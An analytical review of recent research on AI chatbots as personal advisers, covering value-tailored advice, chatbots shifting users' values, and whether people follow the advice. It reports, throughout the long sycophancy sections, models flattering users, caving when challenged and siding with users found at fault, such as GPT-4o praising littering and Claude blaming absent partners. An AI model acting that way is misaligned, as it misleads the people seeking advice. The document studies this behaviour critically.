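A developer could find out users' values beforehand instead of waiting for them to push the chatbot. In their November 2026 study, Poole and Jahanbakhsh took 152 varied value profiles from 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire. They tested the profiles on invented dilemmas that each set two values against each other.

Their method has a model rate how relevant each value is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies that rating by the user's score for the value, which is negative if the user cares about it less than about most others. The two values with the highest products are the ones to stress. Suppose someone asks about a job in another city and scores 0.9 for caring, 1.2 for security and −0.4 for achievement. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.9, 0.6 and −0.4. The method would then prompt the model to stress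 caring and security and to play down achievement.

Another model then rated the values in each reply. The table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given | Rank correlation | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
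| The user's full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the values relevant to the question | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Trained add-ons for those values | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Trained add-ons and the prompt together | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost no help, which is a good reason not to guess people's values from their age or politics. Providing only the relevant values worked better than providing the whole profile. The four kinds of prompt tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked in the same order.

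The reasoning scores fell as the fit improved, though human raters saw a smaller decline, from 4.10 to 3.88 for the combined method. They also saw a smaller benefit. The targeted prompt raised their average rating of how strongly replies expressed the two chosen values only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, so readers may barely notice a change that nearly triples the correlation.

The method worked best for users who put the welfare of others first and worst for those who put achievement, power or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model is prosocial and cautious by default, which makes it harder to steer the other way. Their study measured how well the advice matched a profile, not whether it improved anyone's decisions.

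### What a conversation does to the user's own values

Chatbots also influence their users. Rahman and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by randomly assigning 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the fourth read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The system prompt instructed the chatbots to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

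Each participant advised three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether an 18-year-old should become a personal trainer or study law to please his stepfather. Participants talked with the AI only during the second dilemma, for at most ten minutes. After each dilemma, they filled in a values questionnaire that measured personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) relative to social focus (conservation and self-transcendence).

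| Chatbot | Shift towards personal focus, compared with the fixed text | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The shifts, measured in points on a six-point scale, came mainly from changes in self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, a few minutes later, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

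The direction of the shift fits the low win rate of benevolence in Chen and colleagues' data, but the experiment doesn't show that the models' leaning caused it. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra thinking may have mattered more than anything the chatbot wrote. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option participants recommended, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice. People may also react differently when the dilemma is their own.

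Participants reused words and ideas from their own chats, but neither their advice nor the order of their values became detectably more alike. How much they liked the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a supposedly neutral conversation has influenced someone.

People do not necessarily want a chatbot to agree with them. In the November 2026 experiment *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a values questionnaire and then read three advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranked benevolence above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going shows care. Another recommended it because going would strengthen the person's reputation. The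 third recommended staying home because caring for a friend over the years also means not overextending oneself.

Participants chose to ask the adviser who shared their values but recommended the other option 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser who matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one who matched only their decision. The researchers suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it. Some participants who ranked benevolence first may have wanted to stay home, in which case the adviser classed as opposing them actually agreed with them.

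The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies first. Sharing someone's values is evidently not enough to get permission to act for them. Participants could refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act on its own.

### Whose values should the advice follow?

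Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that chatbots should adapt their advice to the user because what counts as help often depends on who is asking. Someone who puts family first and someone who puts independence first could both be right to respond differently to the same job offer, so a chatbot that gives them the same advice will serve one of them badly.

But a value profile is sensitive information, and the researchers accept that advice that matches a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, whoever gives it. A profile can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues warn that if a chatbot estimates it just after a conversation, it may partly reflect the effect of that conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh propose requiring informed consent that users can withdraw, and telling users when a reply has been tailored. These measures address secrecy better than persuasion, since people can be persuaded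 by advice they know is tailored.

A fixed standard is easier to inspect, because anyone can read it, criticise it and test whether a model follows it. It may also protect people whose values contribute to their problems. If a woman stays with a violent partner out of loyalty, for example, a chatbot should not put loyalty first in its advice just because her profile ranks it first. OpenAI's 2025 Spec limited personalisation in this way by letting it override only guidelines, the lowest level of rule.

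The best reply is that whoever sets a fixed standard decides for every user how much loyalty or ambition should count, so the standard isn't neutral. This is a strong objection to a fixed ranking of values, but a weak one to fixed rules about facts and danger. The woman's priorities don't affect whether her savings will last two months, but they do affect how much she would give up to get away from her manager. A chatbot has little basis for overruling her on that second question.

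Chen and colleagues also worry that a leaning shared by widely used models could make people's decisions more alike. Friends and relatives lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out across a population, while a single model's does not. If 10 million people asked a model whether to move away for work and its leaning changed one decision in a hundred, 100,000 people would move, or stay, because of it. Switching to another chatbot might not help much, since the three models in Chen and colleagues' study leaned the same way, as did the three in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

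The best reply to this worry also comes from Rahman and colleagues, who found that the shift in values soon faded and that people's advice did not converge. This is somewhat reassuring, but a modest convergence could easily go undetected in groups of 50, and one short chat is weak evidence about the effects of months of use. Fading also matters less when someone acts at once. If the woman sends her resignation during the conversation, it will still stand after her priorities return to what they were.

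## Why chatbots agree too readily, and what their agreement does

A model's leaning towards growth or security hardly matters if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it goes along with whatever the user already wants. The woman with the bad manager might read that resigning tomorrow is brave if she sounds determined, or that staying is wise if she sounds afraid. Sycophancy can also leave a student's mistake uncorrected, reinforce a delusion or lead a chatbot to go along with a mistaken medical request. It is hard to measure because agreeing with someone is often right.

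### Telling sycophancy from kindness

If the woman's manager has already driven three people out of the team, a chatbot has good reason to agree with her that his behaviour is unfair. It would show empathy by adding that months of this must be exhausting, which acknowledges her feelings without endorsing a plan. It would be sycophantic to tell her that resigning tomorrow is the right decision, because nothing she has said about her savings supports it.

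A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether it is being sycophantic. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines replies to users who disputed a model's claim. About a third of the replies contained an apology, but 58.7% of these still kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the others. Sycophantic replies can also use dry, academic language. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed and asked if he was in the wrong. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors can't solve this problem on their own, since the same reply may be good support in one conversation and harmful in another.

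*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tests whether models agree with users' mistakes on factual questions. It asks each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out, so the rise in errors measures only the answers that changed to suit the user.

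Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image. This affirmation can contradict what the person wrote, as when someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you." Advice about a quarrel cannot be checked against an agreed set of correct answers, so to measure social sycophancy researchers need some outside judgement of what the person should have been told. Much of the dispute over their results is about where that judgement comes from.

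### How training and conversation produce it

Chatbots' tendency to agree too readily starts with the people who rate their replies. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. If the raters who supply data for preference training even slightly prefer affirming replies, training can amplify that preference.

The standard method first fits a score to the raters' choices, so that the reply they prefer more often scores higher. It then moves the model towards high-scoring replies, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. Take two replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and let p be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. If training runs to its optimum, then:

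odds of agreeing after training = odds before × [p ÷ (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose the model agreed half the time before training and 55% of raters prefer agreement. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^10, or about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time after training. This is only an illustration, since real replies differ in many other ways and training usually stops earlier, but it shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. *When the market asks no price* cites a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which similarly concludes that training produces sycophancy when endorsing the user's belief tends to go with a high score.

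In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic and admitted that it had focused too heavily on short-term user feedback, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

The conversation can add to the agreeableness that training produces. The chatbot usually has only the user's account of a quarrel, and it may also assume that the user wants reassurance. *Social Priors* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers had a model write down its assumptions about a user before replying. The more strongly the model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more its reply tended to validate the user, with a correlation of 0.62. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of such assumptions, the sycophancy of its replies also changed, so the link appears to be causal.

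Stored information about a user can make chatbots agree even more. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving models a memory profile of the user increased their agreement, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who don't like an answer can also argue with it.

### Where it appears in Claude's conversations

Anthropic measured the effect of such arguments in its 2026 study of guidance conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the rest. (An average of those two figures should come out above the 9% that Anthropic gives for all guidance conversations. Rounding explains part of the difference, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remainder.)

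The comparison probably overstates the effect of pushback. An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each conversation partly by whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if somebody challenges it. People may also argue more in conversations that would have gone badly anyway.

Sycophancy varied much more by topic, appearing in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was to blame after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

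Anthropic nevertheless decided to work on relationships first, because that is where most of the sycophantic conversations were.

| Topic | Guidance conversations | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 4,519 (12%) | 25% | about 1,130 |
| Everything else | 33,138 (88%) | about 7% | about 2,260 |
| All guidance | 37,657 | 9% | about 3,390 |

Conversations about relationships made up an eighth of the total but a third of the sycophantic ones. In spirituality, 38% of conversations were sycophantic. Anthropic reports that relationships had the highest number of sycophantic conversations, so spirituality must have had fewer than about 2,970 conversations in all, or 8% of the total.

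Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Anthropic treats this as one reason for the high rate of excessive agreement in relationship conversations. But the risk is only 9 percentage points higher when users push back, so six extra such conversations in a hundred would explain about half a point of the roughly 18-point gap between relationships and other domains. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in arguments about partners than elsewhere, most of the gap must have another cause. One-sided stories are a plausible one, because questions about a partner, unlike those about a pension, usually involve an absent person whose account would differ.

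### What changed in Opus 4.7

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models in April 2026. It identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then included such pushback in the invented relationship scenarios it used for training.

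Anthropic then ran its stress test, in which the new models continued real conversations that had already turned sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other domains, although the new scenarios were all about relationships.

One user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 maintained that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That answer is more useful than simply agreeing or disagreeing, because it separates the messages from the worry behind them.

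The halving doesn't show that the new scenarios reduced sycophancy. Other things also change between models, including the rest of the training data, and any of them could have caused the drop. Sycophancy also fell in unrelated domains, which is equally consistent with a general benefit of the relationship training and a broad improvement from some other cause. To tell which, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the scenarios and one without, and compare them. It has not published such a comparison, and it says it can't make causal claims about the new data.

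The stress test is also deliberately hard, so its rates can't be set beside the 25% from ordinary use.

### How models compare with people

An internal rate of 9% or 25% does not show whether a friend would have done better. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 general advice questions. They ran the tests from March to August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a phrase that many news reports repeated.

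The figure is a gap in percentage points. Based on the counts in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models affirmed the user in an average of 87% of cases and the human advisers in 39%, so the models did so more than twice as often. Both percentages exclude the majority of replies, which took no explicit stand.

| Source of reply | Openly affirmed the user's action | Openly disapproved | Neither | Affirmed, as a share of the first two |
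|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |

GPT-4o openly affirmed people only somewhat more often than the human advisers did, but it expressed disapproval about a tenth as often. For that model at least, the headline figure reflects missing criticism more than extra praise. GPT-5 differed from the human advisers in both respects.

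In a second test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder reports that rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. In one post, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. Readers pointed out that the park had no bins because visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In a third test, on 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, the models sided with the user in 47% of cases on average.

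These tests are evidence against the idea that hearing only one side is enough to cause sycophancy, because Reddit readers saw the same one-sided text as the models and still found fault with its writer.

### Are Reddit verdicts a fair baseline?

The human figure on the forum posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts whose writers had lost the vote. A second group of readers would surely have sided with a few of those writers. The 39% on general advice doesn't have this problem, but nearly all of those human replies were highly rated Reddit comments, with a few from professional columnists. Readers may upvote a blunt comment because it entertains them, even where a friend would have made the point more gently or said nothing.

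In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, printed a letter on this point by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but doubted the baseline of top-rated comments and expert replies. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng writes that these may not capture real social life, in which people are also likely to flatter one another.

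Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role. An editor, a friend and a neutral outsider should not agree equally often, and users often treat one chatbot as all of them. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many people see AI as a neutral source, and their results held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. They accept that it is an open question whether close friends would have differed more or less from the models.

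Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Reddit in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, where they say the site's norm is to be argumentative. They tested a better-matched alternative. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant. Using grading prompts that Cheng and colleagues had validated, they found that ChatGPT affirmed the user's choice in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%.

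The 40-point gap is nearly as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found, which is good evidence that the way people talk on Reddit didn't create the difference. However, ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, so ChatGPT had many more chances to say something affirming. The human advisers also challenged people in only 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT in none. Splitting a lottery prize is also a much milder matter than a family quarrel.

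The same experiment shows how far a model can move towards its user. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The preferences a model expresses in isolation, as in tests of win rates, may therefore poorly predict the advice it gives. Final donations did not differ detectably between the groups, including one that received no advice.

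### What agreement does in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how affirmation affects people in a dispute. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the affirmed groups differed from the others, in points on a seven-point scale.

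| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair here means apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

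The warmth of the wording did not change these effects. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. Affirmation also raised trust in the chatbot by 6 to 9% and willingness to use it again by 13%.

One likely mechanism is that the affirming chatbot rarely asked users to consider how things looked to the other person. Fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chats did so. Cheng told Stanford that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, although such friction can be productive. The psychologist Anat Perry also discusses social friction in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published on the same day as the paper.

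The main weakness is that the experiment compared affirmation only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The percentages they report imply that people in the live chats rated themselves at about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that had no chat, the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from affirmation raising the ratings and how much from disapproval lowering them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral condition and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

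The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants were presumably in the right, and for them the affirming chatbot gave the better answer. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence on this point because other readers had judged the people who posted them to be at fault.

### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total and compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot was GPT-4o with an instruction to support the user's views. For the neutral one, GPT-4o wrote a reply without that instruction, and the researchers used a second step to remove any remaining validation. The need for this step suggests that GPT-4o tends to validate users by default.

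They also tested the conflict question directly in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

This result makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. It doesn't refute their finding, because the two teams measured different things. A man can become surer that he was right to skip his brother's wedding, and less inclined to apologise, without thinking any worse of his brother. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how sure people are that they were right, and how willing they are to repair the relationship, after affirming, neutral and critical conversations, and in a group that had no conversation.

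The largest of the five studies included a chatbot that challenged users, as well as the sycophantic and neutral ones. People felt more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the challenging one, but no more certain than after talking to the neutral one.

### Three weeks of use

In that study, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or discussed personal topics with one of the three in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

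By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed how people felt about the time they spent with others, but it did not reduce that time (d = −0.03).

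Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot understands people without effort on their part, they expect more understanding from everyone else. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic one, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. An earlier study in the series also supports this idea. Its 592 participants each discussed a personal problem once, with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (d = 0.18), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

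These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. The trial compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happier with none. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the effect would grow, level off or fade as people got used to the flattery. Still, because people were assigned at random, sycophancy is the most likely cause of the difference, which a survey of existing users couldn't establish.

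### Why choice and warnings may not help

Even if flattery does harm, many users prefer it after trying something else. In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled chatbots and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

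*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that participants rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47). They did not perceive the unmodified chatbot significantly differently from the sycophantic versions, so its ordinary manner may already have been close to what they liked.

Legislators have considered warning labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered moral trust (d = −0.18), but did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right (d = −0.08) or increase their willingness to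 repair the conflict (d = 0.06). The confidence intervals are consistent with a small benefit, but not with one large enough to offset effects as large as those Cheng and colleagues report.

The remaining option is to change the models themselves, but a developer who trains against agreement can make a model too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore measures excessive criticism as well as sycophancy, and leaves open whose judgements a model should match. Tests also need to cover the product people use, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that sycophancy can differ between a consumer app and the programming interface through which most researchers reach the same model. The improvement that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 is only a fall in sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether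 the model also became harsher with users who were right.

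## Whether people follow the advice and whether it helps them

A chatbot's flattery or leanings matter more if people act on what it tells them. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether they do in a study of 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but that a few weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies.

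### A 20-minute talk with GPT-4o

Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that area, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or felt badly treated by a manager. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight conditions covered every combination of three choices in the system prompt: whether it stressed safety or mentioned it only briefly, whether it asked for specific steps or allowed any kind of advice, and whether it included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done and how they felt.

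| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby or interest (control) | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, all eight conditions | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, no personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, with personal information | 77.7% |

The control figure is high because GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when people only wanted to talk about a hobby. Someone who tried a board game it recommended could truthfully say they had followed its advice.

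The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some participants would have taken the same step anyway. A man who sleeps badly may already have been planning to give up evening coffee when GPT-4o suggested it. The researchers did not ask people who had similar problems but received no advice whether they had made such changes, so the trial can't show how many decisions the chatbot changed.

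### Severe problems and high stakes

People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow it when they rated their problem as very severe, but even then 62% said they had followed it.

The researchers also had a model rate the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. The stakes had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice, and people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on chatbots less when the stakes are higher, and that developers therefore can't count on users to be careful. This may be too pessimistic, because following high-stakes advice is sensible if the advice is good. Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the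 trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to divorce.

Participants followed advice more often when it surprised them, and younger people and experienced chatbot users followed it more often than others. A conversation's overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis they followed it more often when GPT-4o had flattered them. The researchers did not randomize any of these factors, so they may not have caused people to follow the advice.

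### How often the advice was harmful

A separate program checked each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people (0.96%) would have received at least one of them. Stressing safety in the system prompt did not detectably reduce the rate.

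The share is small for one conversation, but if 10 million people had a similar conversation without a filter, about 96,000 would see a potentially harmful reply. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out harmful replies that the filter missed. In testing, the filter told clearly safe advice from clearly harmful advice 96% of the time. But the professionals whose ratings were used to train it often disagreed about how harmful a reply was. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

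The filter also limits what the trial can show about harm, because it kept the worst replies from participants. The well-being results therefore apply to a safer product than GPT-4o on its own.

### No lasting gain in well-being

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score, whose unit is roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off (by 0.09) than those who had talked about hobbies. At follow-up they were 0.02 worse off, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Any lasting advantage over talking about hobbies is therefore probably small.

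People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so it may not have been due to the advice. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. The averages also did not hide a group harmed by the advice, since roughly 6 to 8% of participants in every condition, including the control, developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety or got clearly worse.

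The trial had no group without a conversation, so it doesn't show whether advice or a chat about hobbies was better than nothing. It shows only that advice did no more for well-being than the hobby chats, which lifted people's mood for a short time. A broad well-being score could also miss a specific benefit, such as getting a mole checked.

The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Participants had a single session, while many people now use chatbots that remember months of conversations.

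### When the chatbot knows the user

Giving the chatbot personal information was the only one of the three system prompt choices that reliably changed how many people followed the advice. It raised the share by about 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 8). It also slightly improved well-being at follow-up (by 0.05) compared with advice that used no personal information, but not compared with the hobby chats. The chatbot had only background details and questionnaire answers, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that products with long memories could have a larger effect.

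A Google DeepMind study suggests that the effect may not always go in this direction. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, the second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third group's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire.

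After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than those in the first group (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the questionnaire). These values are larger than an ordinary d would be, because the researchers divided by the variation that remained after allowing for stable differences between people. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon, but this is a poor explanation for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise their replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have caused the difference. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially for the questionnaire group.

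Akbulut and colleagues asked people each day how they felt about the advice, whereas the British trial asked its participants weeks later what they had done.

Repeated use changed people's attitudes more than personalisation did. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the days went on. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in the unpersonalised and memory groups. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, although only the difference for experts was statistically significant. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of chatbot use on this fall from the effect of spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

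### AI advice and human advice

The value of a chatbot's advice also depends on what help people would have had without it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' advice with advice from strangers online. For each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, the study compared two highly rated comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, coaches and human resources staff. They rated the responses without knowing who had written them.

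They ranked both models above even the top Reddit comment, and the gap widened when they judged which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure, although GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic. Newer models therefore don't necessarily give better advice, which is one reason not to assume that the British trial would have better results today.

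Some of the models' advantage seems to come from presentation. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model fill gaps in the top Reddit comments while keeping their message and voice. A new group of 49 raters ranked these edited comments best overall, ahead of GPT-4o replies edited the same way. Editing lengthened the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317, so the raters may have been rewarding thoroughness. But they ranked the edited GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit.

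In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including overall quality (d = 0.27) and fit with the person's situation (d = 0.39). They also thought the AI advice was more likely than advice from an online community to mislead someone who knew little about money.

All these raters were judging advice to somebody else, and nobody followed up the people who had asked for it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants made a decision of their own. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 rated the advice far higher than others rated advice from a person (d = 0.89). But donations did not differ detectably, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The evidence that AI advice had no effect is weak, so it may have reduced giving a little.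 The experiment can't show whether anyone decided well, because there is no correct amount to give, but it does show that people can think highly of advice that barely changes what they do.

### Two weeks without AI

Studies of single conversations can't show how regular use affects the rest of someone's life. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these effects in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

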